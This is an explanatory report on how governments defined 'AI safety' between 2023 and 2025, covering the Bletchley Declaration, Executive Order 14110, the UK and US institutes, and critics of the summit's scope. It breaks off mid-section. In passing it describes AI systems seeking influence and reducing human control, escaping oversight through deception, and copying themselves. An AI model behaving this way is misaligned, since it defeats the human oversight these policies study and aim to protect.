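# How governments defined AI safety, 2023–2025: the Bletchley Declaration, the US executive order, the safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

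## What are these documents, and how does each set the limits of "safety"?

Between October 2023 and January 2025, governments wrote or commissioned five documents about "AI safety", which broadly means preventing harm from artificial intelligence. They are a US executive order, an international declaration, the founding papers of two national institutes, and a scientific report by a large group of experts. The documents differ on whether AI harms such as biased hiring software, a chatbot's help with a biological weapon, and the loss of office jobs to automation count as safety problems.

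The immediate background to these documents was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Within a year of the release, both the UK and the US had decided to set up public bodies that could examine AI systems like ChatGPT themselves.

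| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union agree to the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit |
| 2 November 2023 | The UK publishes the founding paper of its AI Safety Institute |
| November 2023 | The US vice president announces a US AI Safety Institute |
| 17 May 2024 | The interim version of the International AI Safety Report appears |
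| 21 May 2024 | The US institute's strategic vision appears as the second summit opens in Seoul |
| 20 January 2025 | President Donald Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| January 2025 | The full International AI Safety Report appears |

### What force each document had

Only the executive order carried legal force. An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to the executive branch, and it takes effect without a vote in Congress. Much of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) consists of tasks with deadlines. For instance, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, produce guidelines for developing and testing AI. The order did not bind independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Biden could only encourage to take part. It applied to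 companies indirectly, through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to use that law to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs and safety tests. The closing section rules out lawsuits, so a person harmed by AI could not take an agency to court for neglecting its instructions.

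A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order. Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note to the US Code reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The revocation did not automatically undo everything agencies had already done. In a further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, Trump told senior advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

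The Bletchley Declaration is a political statement, and its verbs are "affirm", "resolve", "welcome" and "encourage". The governments agreed to it on the first day of a two-day summit at Bletchley Park in England, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) commits them to cooperate on research, build policies suited to the risks and meet again in 2024. It sets no penalties and creates no body to monitor compliance. It also gives governments discretion, with phrases such as "as appropriate" and a reminder that national approaches may differ. That looseness probably helped to get the United States, China and the European Union to agree to a single text.

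The UK institute's founding paper is a command paper, a policy statement presented to Parliament by ministers. It is not an Act and gave the institute no legal powers. The paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The institute relied on pledges from AI companies for access to the most advanced systems they make.

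The US institute had a similar basis. NIST set it up within the agency at Biden's direction, without a dedicated act of Congress. The vice president announced the institute in November 2023, according to a timeline from NIST (2024), and its strategic vision, a plan of work, followed in May 2024. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarises the vision's goals as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice, and supporting the institutions and communities working on AI safety. None of this obliged companies to do anything. Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025; Kyle (2025), Donelan's successor as technology secretary, announced the British change on 14 February.

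The International AI Safety Report has a more awkward status because governments asked for it but do not own its conclusions. The countries at Bletchley agreed to a survey of the science, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the interim findings of 75 experts, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) presented the full findings of 96. Thirty governments, the EU and the United Nations nominated members of the advisory panel, as did the OECD for the full version. The UK institute housed the secretariat, and ministers wrote forewords.

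Even so, the writers had full discretion over the content, and both versions carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any government that supported it. Neither version recommends policies. The report is therefore good evidence of what experts took "AI safety" to include when governments asked them, but weak evidence of what any one government believed.

### Kinds of AI and kinds of harm

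The documents share a small vocabulary, though they do not all use it in the same way.

General-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide variety of tasks, or developers can adapt it to do so. Narrow AI performs one task or a small set of tasks, such as ranking search results or screening job applicants. Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Models that met this definition in November 2023 have long since fallen behind, so a promise about "frontier AI" covers different systems each year even if its wording stays the same.

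The International AI Safety Report also counts some specialized systems as general-purpose AI. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, qualifies because it performs many distinct tasks within a single field. A general-purpose model keeps that status after a company adapts it to one job. Suppose two employers screen applicants, one with a tool built on a chatbot's underlying model and the other with a classifier built only for screening. The report covers the first tool but not the second, even if both reject the same people for the same bad reasons.

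Misuse is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause, such as a cyberattack planned with a model's help. The International AI Safety Report calls this "malicious use". A malfunction is accidental harm from a system that fails or behaves in unintended ways, such as a chatbot that gives a patient false medical advice. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer effectively constrain what an AI system does. In January 2025 the report described this as a hypothetical future scenario and noted broad agreement that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it. Societal harms, such as discrimination, disinformation, job loss and loss of privacy, arise as AI spreads through society, often without a single identifiable incident.

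These categories overlap, and the same harm appears under different headings in different documents. Biden's order lists bias among "societal harms", and the UK institute's paper puts it under "societal impacts", but the International AI Safety Report classes it as a malfunction, alongside loss of control. The report puts job loss and threats to privacy under "systemic risks", a phrase that EU law reserves for risks specific to the most capable models. The UK paper lists persuasion twice, as something malicious actors might exploit and as an effect on society. Anyone comparing the documents therefore has to look for each harm by name, because the headings would mislead.

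### Reading scope without an agreed definition

The UK government's introduction to the Bletchley summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), states that AI safety "does not currently have a universally agreed definition". The US institute acknowledged the same in its vision of May 2024. The UK institute's founding paper notes that "frontier AI" and "advanced AI" are also contested terms, and offers its own working definitions of them.

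Two of the five documents, Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration, do not define safety, so readers cannot look up a definition to find out what these documents cover. The order has "safe" in its title, and its third section defines 33 terms or groups of terms, from "agency" to "watermarking", but "safety" is not among them.

A more dependable method is to judge a document's scope by four things: its definition of safety, if it has one; the AI systems it covers; the harms it lists; and the tasks it assigns. In a well-drafted statute these would probably all imply the same scope, but in these documents they often don't.

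A broad definition of harm has almost no drawbacks for its drafters, because it offends no one, commits no money and leaves room for later work. The first real limit on "safety" comes from the choice of systems. A document that concerns only frontier AI excludes most of the AI that banks, hospitals and employers were using in 2023, however broadly it defines harm.

A harm can fall within the definition of safety and still be left off the agenda, partly because other bodies are already dealing with it. In the summit introduction, UK government officials defined safety to include harms of nearly every type, but focused the summit on two risks, misuse and loss of control. They argued that misinformation, bias and mass automation were better dealt with in existing international forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and through each country's domestic processes, without denying that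 these harms were serious.

An institute's tasks depend on its staff, money, access and methods. A small team can test in a laboratory whether a model helps a novice find a software flaw. Finding out whether chatbots are eroding trust in public institutions is much harder, and the UK institute acknowledged that such evaluations might have to wait for usage data and incident reports after a model's release. So even an institute that takes both problems seriously is likely to have results on software flaws sooner.

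One document can also set different limits for different tasks. Biden's order defined AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set, which covers nearly every AI system. But the reporting duty on developers applied only to "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, that meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Critics may therefore be reading the order accurately whether they call it sweeping or narrow.

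When the four conflict, the tasks are usually the best guide to what a government did, because they show where the staff and money went. The definition matters more for what an institution could do later without a new mandate.

The UK institute's founding paper defines AI safety to cover deliberate and accidental harms, including psychological, social and economic ones, whether they affect one person or the whole world. It also names societal impacts, among them bias, privacy and effects on democracy, as one of four areas for early evaluations. In May 2024 the institute published its first technical results, from tests of five publicly available language models. The UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) lists cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, the strength of the models' safeguards, and autonomous systems as the areas tested, but not societal impacts.

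One early exercise by a new team is weak evidence of a lasting choice, but the gap remained later in 2024, when the UK and US institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST lists the four domains as biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards.

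## What did the Bletchley summit and its declaration count as a safety risk?

The UK government invited countries to Bletchley Park to discuss two kinds of risk from the most advanced AI, misuse and loss of control, and the declaration they agreed there focuses mostly on these. But British officials had also defined safety so broadly that it covered almost any harm from AI, and one paragraph of the declaration calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important". Different passages therefore support different conclusions about whether discrimination by an AI system counted as a safety risk at Bletchley.

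### A wide definition and a narrow agenda

Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023. He wanted the UK to become "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. Shortly before the summit, he said that only the companies building frontier models were testing them, and that even they did not fully understand the technology.

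The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, last updated on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened, defined AI safety as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". It included almost every type of harm, on any scale, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition therefore covers loan software that wrongly turns people down and a chatbot that deepens a user's depression. The UK AI Safety Institute's founding paper reused it with slight changes.

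Officials then narrowed the summit's scope by type of system. Their diagram of the scope, which also appears in the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, includes frontier models and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes "low risk narrow systems" and general-purpose models below the frontier. The loan software is presumably one of the low-risk systems.

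For the systems that remained, officials chose two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Their examples of misuse were fairly concrete: using new AI capabilities to carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, or to interfere with a critical system. They were much vaguer about loss of control, giving no example and referring only to advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions".

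The same page lists misinformation, bias and mass automation as issues for others to handle. Officials wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative" of existing work, and they pointed to work at the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative), the Council of Europe (a human rights body) and the Hiroshima AI Process (a G7 project on advanced AI). For the UK itself, they pointed to the government's white paper on AI regulation. An earlier version of the introduction, which the UK government wrote before the October workshops, has the same definition and the same two risks. Officials had therefore settled on this scope well before the protests of the summit's final days.

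Frontier AI can also cause the harms that the summit referred to other forums. The introduction acknowledges that AI "both at the frontier and not" can spread misinformation and discriminate. If the model behind ChatGPT wrote sexist job references, that harm would come from frontier AI but still fall outside the summit's two priorities. Referring bias to other forums was reasonable for a two-day meeting, but it does little to define safety, and it depends on those forums addressing the problem.

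### The declaration, paragraph by paragraph

The scope of "safety" varies across the declaration's ten paragraphs. In the first, governments affirm that everyone should design, develop, deploy and use AI "in a manner that is safe", whatever kind of AI it is. The second lists areas where AI is already used, including housing, employment, health and justice, and calls for its safe development. On these two paragraphs alone, a biased tenant-screening tool could reasonably count as a safety problem.

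The declaration's third paragraph lists safety as one of ten matters that governments recognise "needs to be addressed", in the UK government's published text. In order, the ten are human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation and privacy. Since fairness and bias mitigation are listed separately, safety can hardly include them. The summit introduction, whose definition covers many types of harm, implies that it does. The third paragraph also notes the potential for unforeseen risks from AI that manipulates content or generates deceptive content. It ends by affirming the "necessity and urgency" of dealing with all these issues, but doesn't assign anyone a task.

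Most people who cite Bletchley on risk mean the declaration's fourth paragraph. It begins by stating that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, and that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, as well as cases where frontier AI "may amplify risks such as disinformation". The paragraph thus includes disinformation, but as an old problem that AI could make worse, and "such as" leaves room for other problems of the same kind.

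One reason the declaration gives for the concern is that nobody fully understands what these models can do, so their capabilities are hard to predict. This reasoning gives more weight to harms with little evidence than to well-documented ones. Researchers had documented biased algorithms for years, so by this reasoning bias was less of a frontier concern. Several critics of the summit thought the well-documented harms should take priority.

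#### The clause on narrow AI

The declaration's fourth paragraph also includes some narrow AI in the frontier: "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Taken literally, this would include a hiring tool that rejects women, but the governments did not explain which narrow AI is "relevant". The phrase is set between dashes, and the sentence then continues with "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It is unclear whether narrow systems also have to meet this condition, or what matching the most advanced models would mean for a tool that does only one thing.

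Officials wrote in the summit introduction that they could not know "how narrow or general the riskiest AI systems of the future will be", and the only example in their diagram is AI for bioengineering. The clause was therefore probably a precaution about specialised scientific tools. The discussion paper gave even those little attention. It set aside powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, although it did discuss how a chatbot might help someone use one.

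#### "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"

The declaration's best-known phrase is a warning that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intends it. The declaration attributes this danger to the models' "most significant capabilities". The governments did not define "catastrophic", estimate how likely such harm was, or claim that any existing model could cause it. The word "existential" does not appear in the text.

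Some of this caution was added late in the drafting. In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, Ellen Milligan and Jillian Deutsch of Bloomberg (2023) quote passages from a draft dated 16 October, which can be compared with the final version.

| Subject | Draft, 16 October 2023 | Final text, 1 November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
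| Control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Narrow AI | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| What frontier developers make | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The final declaration kept the word "catastrophic" from the draft but dropped "dangerous". It is not clear who asked for the changes. The new wording on control is milder, since it no longer suggests that an AI system might try to gain power. It is also broader, since it covers ordinary departures from human intent, such as misreading an instruction. The draft's vocabulary remains in one place, the UK government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023),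 which describes frontier capabilities as "potentially dangerous".

### Who agreed, and what they agreed to do

The 28 countries included the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Ukraine, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The European Union agreed separately from its member states, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one of the summit's risk discussions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs an AI programme at Cambridge, welcomed the text in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) as showing international consensus that frontier AI poses significant risks.

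The governments agreed on fairly modest promises in the declaration's fifth paragraph. They resolved to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI" through existing forums and other initiatives. For risks specific to frontier AI, they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, bring in more countries and hold further summits. Under the same paragraph, governments should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and each may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

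The rest of the declaration is almost entirely about frontier AI. Under it, developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. Governments encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. The governments' own agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop national policies based on those risks, with better evaluation metrics and more technical capacity in the public sector. They also promised to support an international research network on frontier AI safety. The declaration sets out no comparable programme for the ten issues listed in its third paragraph.

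*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a study of the bodies that governments set up around this time, ties "safety" in the declaration to the significant risks of frontier AI. According to the study, one advantage of this reading is that it leaves many other risks to specialised agencies, which can handle them better because AI affects so many sectors. The reading seems right for the declaration's commitments but fits its first two paragraphs less well.

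The press release goes further than the declaration by treating bias as a risk outside frontier AI. In it, the UK government reported that countries had "noted the risks beyond frontier AI, including bias and privacy". The declaration's third paragraph covers bias in AI generally, which includes frontier models, and the government's own discussion paper describes bias in those models at some length.

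### Wider harms in the discussion paper and at the summit

The UK published that paper on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The government presented it as background for discussion, not as official policy, so it shows what ministers put before delegates but not necessarily what ministers meant by safety.

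The paper sorts risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Under societal harms, which the summit introduction had sent to other forums, the authors covered three subjects:

- **A worse information environment.** Models make realistic false content cheap, and they also produce errors that users pass on without knowing. The authors cited research by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which 30% of UK adults who go online were unsure about the truthfulness of information or did not consider it.
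- **Disruption to jobs.** Studies put IT, finance and law among the most exposed sectors, though the authors thought the effects uncertain and open to influence.
- **Bias.** Frontier models absorb stereotypes from their training text. Removing race and gender from the data generally does not help, because a model can infer them from names and locations. The authors were most worried about recruitment, lending and healthcare.

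They also warned that a few companies might come to dominate the market, and treated this as something that could make other risks worse.

The three headings overlap. Disinformation, for example, is a societal harm when it spreads by accident and misuse when someone spreads it on purpose. The chapter on loss of control describes two routes. In one, AI systems actively seek influence, though the chapter notes that experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. In the other, people hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, until it becomes hard to take those decisions back. The chapter's examples of harm already under way on the second route involve systems in ordinary use that don't need a frontier model: recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients.

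According to the section on bias, discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The declaration lists "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among its frontier risks. On the governments' own terms, then, a frontier model that discriminates when its developers did not want it to is a frontier safety risk. This reasoning could have changed the summit's agenda if anyone had followed it through. It does not cover a company that builds a discriminatory system knowingly or without caring, because that system would not be misaligned with the company's intent. Even so, it weakens any claim that bias and loss of control are wholly different subjects.

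Wider harms got more time at the summit than the introduction had suggested. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's eight roundtables, four of which were on risks. Three of these dealt with misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the fourth, on the integration of frontier AI into society, which covered crime, elections and global inequality.

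The loss-of-control group concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk", but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. Schaake's group concluded that the societal risks of known frontier models were "an existential threat" to democracy, human and civil rights, fairness and equality. It recommended that governments clarify how existing privacy and liability rules apply to AI, and that model evaluations include social measures and account for the setting in which people use the models.

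According to the Chair's summary, which the UK government published on the second day, participants recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing, but held "a range of views" on which risks should come first. Many wanted governments to tackle current harms at the same time, including false stories that could threaten elections, AI-assisted crime, inequality and discrimination. Some participants raised market concentration or the environmental impact of AI. Military AI also came up, though it was not the main subject on either day. As host, the UK had an incentive to present the meeting as harmonious, so its account of these differences is fairly good evidence that they were real.

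### The argument over the summit's scope

Critics began objecting before the summit's scope was published. In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, argued in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that the government's definition of safety "must be an expansive one". Two of its staff, Davies and Birtwistle, made the fuller case that September in *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (2023). They divided AI harms into accidents, misuse, supply-chain harms and structural harms, and thought all four could reasonably belong to AI safety. Supply-chain harms come from making AI, for example through poor labour practices or environmental damage. Structural harms come from changes to whole systems, such as a few companies gaining too much power. Neither type fits easily under misuse or loss of control.

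Davies and Birtwistle based their argument partly on how people use the word "safety" in other fields. Safety rules for medicines, air travel and food exist to maintain public trust and protect things people value, and they saw no reason to define safety more narrowly for AI. They also doubted that "frontier" was a workable limit. There was no agreed test for whether a model was at the frontier, and the frontier would keep moving. More importantly, they argued, risk depends on where people use a system as well as on how capable it is, so a model far behind the frontier can do serious damage in a new setting.

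Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, University of Edinburgh academics, objected to the expertise behind the government's plans. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, they described car safety features that engineers had designed around the average male body, so women died in crashes at much higher rates. They asked "'low risk' to whom?" about the systems that the summit left out as low risk.

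The most public protest was an open letter to Sunak on 30 October from more than 100 organisations and individuals. Connected by Data, a campaign group, coordinated it with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. Signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks, while companies that built frontier systems were helping to shape the rules. Their concerns included "being fired from your job by algorithm", unfair profiling for loans, predictive policing and biometric surveillance. They argued that making AI "truly safe" required dealing with these problems, and that doing so would lay the foundations for managing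 future risks.

Some critics attended the summit. On 1 November a group of civil society participants published the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), which asked governments to regulate "the full range of risks" and to start by enforcing existing laws. Schaake, who chaired the roundtable on society, signed it. So did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, which suggests that the dispute was not simply between people worried about the present and people worried about the future. The next day Amba Kak, head of the AI Now Institute, told leaders and company executives that a handful of firms were entrenching their dominance over the economy and social institutions (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). US Vice President Kamala Harris also argued for a wider view of AI safety in a speech in London that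 week.

The government's definition of frontier models covers those that match the best of the day as well as those that exceed them, and the discussion paper names the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Some of the criticism was therefore inaccurate. Tech Monitor described frontier models as larger or more powerful than any then available, Vallor and Luger thought the summit was about systems "not yet in deployment", and Davies and Birtwistle feared that a definition based on extreme risks would exclude every existing system. Misuse was already happening in 2023, when, according to the discussion paper, criminals were using AI to impersonate trusted contacts and write convincing phishing messages. "Speculative" was a fairer word for loss of control, which the paper calls "hypothetical and hotly disputed" as a catastrophic risk.

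The UK's main defence of the short agenda was that other bodies were already dealing with the remaining harms. This was partly true internationally, since the Council of Europe was negotiating the first treaty on AI and human rights, and the G7 countries planned projects on disinformation and election integrity. A short agenda also suited a meeting that officials wanted to keep "small and focused". But China belonged to none of the four forums that officials had named, so referring bias and misinformation to them left China, which attended the summit, out of those discussions. The later summits in Seoul and Paris covered a broader set of subjects.

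The defence was weaker in Britain. In its July briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited legal analysis it had commissioned, showing that people affected by AI-assisted decisions often lacked adequate protection or a practical way to get redress. The institute also warned that a data protection bill then before Parliament would weaken existing safeguards. It gave recruitment as one example of a field that no regulator comprehensively monitored. The summit's definition of safety covered biased recruitment software, but its agenda did not, and a British jobseeker rejected by such software would have struggled to find the regulator responsible.

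## What did the US executive order mean by "safe, secure, and trustworthy"?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. In the order, "safety" mostly means preventing physical harm and threats to national security. Biden also gave agencies many tasks on discrimination, jobs, consumer protection and privacy, but under other headings. The order therefore treats biased hiring software as a civil rights problem, not a safety one, although the British definition of safety used at Bletchley would have covered it.

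This reading depends on the structure of the order, which fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The order defines 33 terms, but not "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy", which all appear in its title.

### One principle out of eight

Section 2 of the order sets out eight principles, and sections 4 to 11 turn them into tasks in the same sequence.

| Principle | Section | Example of a task |
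| --- | --- | --- |
| AI must be safe and secure | 4 | Make developers of the largest models report their test results |
| Innovation and competition | 5 | Start a pilot programme that shares computing power and data with researchers |
| Support for workers | 6 | Report on how agencies could help people who lose jobs to AI |
| Equity and civil rights | 7 | Issue guidance on discrimination in tenant screening |
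| Protection of consumers | 8 | Write a strategic plan for AI in health and human services |
| Privacy and civil liberties | 9 | Review the personal data that agencies buy from data brokers |
| The government's own use of AI | 10 | Set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety |
| Leadership abroad | 11 | Work with allies on a framework for managing AI risks |

The executive order's safety principle requires reliable, standardised tests of AI systems before anyone uses them. It lists dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure such as power grids, and other areas of national security.

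The same principle calls for AI that is "ethically developed" and complies with federal law. Since federal law bans discrimination in hiring, a lawyer could argue that biased hiring software fails the safety principle. But that reading would make nearly any illegal use of AI a safety problem, and the separate principle on civil rights would be largely redundant.

Biden's language on civil rights was stronger than the tasks he set. He wrote that his administration would not tolerate AI that disadvantages people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice", and he named hiring, housing and healthcare as areas where this had happened. The Secretary of Labor had a year to publish guidance on AI and discrimination in hiring, but only for federal contractors. The Secretary of Housing and Urban Development had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening. Biden could only encourage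 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to have lenders check their models for bias. Guidance of this kind explains existing law and creates no new duties for the companies that make or use the software. The new duties for AI developers were all in section 4.

### The dangers in section 4

The most important term in section 4 is "dual-use foundation model". A model had to meet five conditions to count as one:

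1. Its developer trained it on broad data.
2. It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from raw data without human labels.
3. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training.
4. It works in a wide range of contexts.
5. It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

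Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to build, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- carrying out powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many targets;
- escaping human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities. This was sensible because users sometimes find ways around safeguards, and anyone who has a copy of the model may be able to remove them.

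The examples match the two risks on the Bletchley agenda, misuse and loss of control, though the order is more specific about the second.

Biden introduced the examples with "such as", so other dangers could count too. Bias is still hard to fit in, because the fifth condition depends on what a model is good at, and software that wrongly rejects qualified women is usually performing badly. A definition based on dangerous abilities covers misuse and loss of control, but it will miss most harms that come from poor performance.

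The rest of section 4 covers more than large models. Agencies had to assess each year how AI might make critical infrastructure more vulnerable to failures and attacks. The Department of Homeland Security had to evaluate how AI could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Biden also wanted companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the companies used AI. Agencies that fund life-science research were to make their grantees buy only from companies that screened orders. The aim was to keep someone who had an AI system's advice on making a weapon from getting the DNA to build it.

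Section 4 also covers "synthetic content", meaning text, images, audio and video that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. The Commerce Department had to report on ways to label and detect it, and on ways to stop AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. These are harms to individuals rather than threats to national security, so the section on safety covers somewhat more than weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems escaping human control.

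### What developers had to report

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. The company had to describe its training plans and how it protected the training process from attack. It also had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) and how it kept them secure.

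The company also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. These tests were to follow NIST's guidelines. Until NIST wrote them, companies had to report any tests they had done on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

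The duty covered the results of "any" testing, so a company that had not tested its model for help with biological weapons had no such results to report. These provisions did not give the Commerce Department power to stop a release if the results were alarming. The duty gave the government information about the most powerful models, and possibly some early warning, but it set no safety standard for them.

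The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks.

### Models on either side of the threshold

As an interim rule, the order required a report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that was in one data centre, had fast links between its machines and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second.

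A company with a cluster of exactly that size must report it, whatever the cluster is used for. Training rarely uses all of a cluster's theoretical capacity. If the company averages 40% of it, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second, a training run would pass 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table compares four invented models, three of which the company trains on this cluster.

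| Invented model | Training | Total operations | Report due? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot A | 30 days on the cluster | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Chatbot B | 28 days on the cluster | 9.7 × 10^25 | No |
| DNA model | 1 hour on the cluster | 1.4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Hiring software | 1 hour on one machine, at 10^14 operations per second | 3.6 × 10^17 | No |

The two chatbots would probably be very hard to tell apart in use. Any numerical limit has this drawback, but this one had the practical advantage that a company can estimate the computing power of a training run before it starts, when nobody can yet measure what the finished model will be able to do.

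A more serious weakness is that computing power is only indirect evidence of danger. A developer with a more efficient training method could build a more capable model and stay under the limit. Chatbot B might meet all five conditions for a dual-use foundation model without its developer having to report it. Conversely, a developer would have to report the DNA model even though it might have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters and its training data is hardly broad.

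The lower threshold for biological models resembles the Bletchley Declaration's clause on "relevant specific narrow AI", but it is much easier to apply because it is a number. However, the order does not define how much biological data makes a model "primarily" biological.

The hiring software falls short of the limit by a factor of about 280 million, so its developer would not have to submit a report even if the software rejected every applicant over 50.

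### Where bias entered the safety provisions

The order fails to separate safety from discrimination in at least two places. One is its definition of red-teaming, which includes looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs from an AI system". Developers of the largest models had to report their red-teaming results, which could have included tests for bias if NIST had put bias in its guidelines. But bias isn't among the four subjects they had to report on until those guidelines were ready, which suggests that discrimination was not what Biden's advisers most wanted to hear about.

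The other gap is in section 8, on consumers. Biden gave the Department of Health and Human Services a year to set up an "AI safety program" with Patient Safety Organizations, voluntary bodies that collect and study reports of medical errors. The programme was to develop a common way of identifying clinical errors caused by AI, plan a central record of incidents that harm patients or caregivers, including "through bias or discrimination", and recommend ways to avoid them.

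The order therefore explicitly treated bias in hospitals as a safety problem. If an algorithm tended to miss heart attacks in women, the programme would treat that as a safety incident, regardless of the model's size or the computing power behind it. The order probably used this wider meaning of safety because medicine already did. Patient safety covers anything that injures a patient, including a missed diagnosis caused by biased data.

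Elsewhere the order usually treats safety as separate from rights and nondiscrimination. It refers to AI that could "jeopardize safety or rights" and to "safe and rights-respecting AI". It tells the Department of Education to address "safe, responsible, and nondiscriminatory" uses. It also lists "discriminatory" and "unsafe" separately among the outputs agencies should guard against. If safety already included freedom from discrimination, much of this wording would be redundant. Legal writing is often redundant, so no single phrase proves much, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

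### Harris's speech in London

US Vice President Kamala Harris proposed a much wider meaning of "safety" in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, while delegates were meeting at Bletchley Park. She joined them the next day. The speech was intended to influence what the word meant. A White House official listed "Defining AI Safety" among its three goals in a press briefing reproduced by The American Presidency Project (2023).

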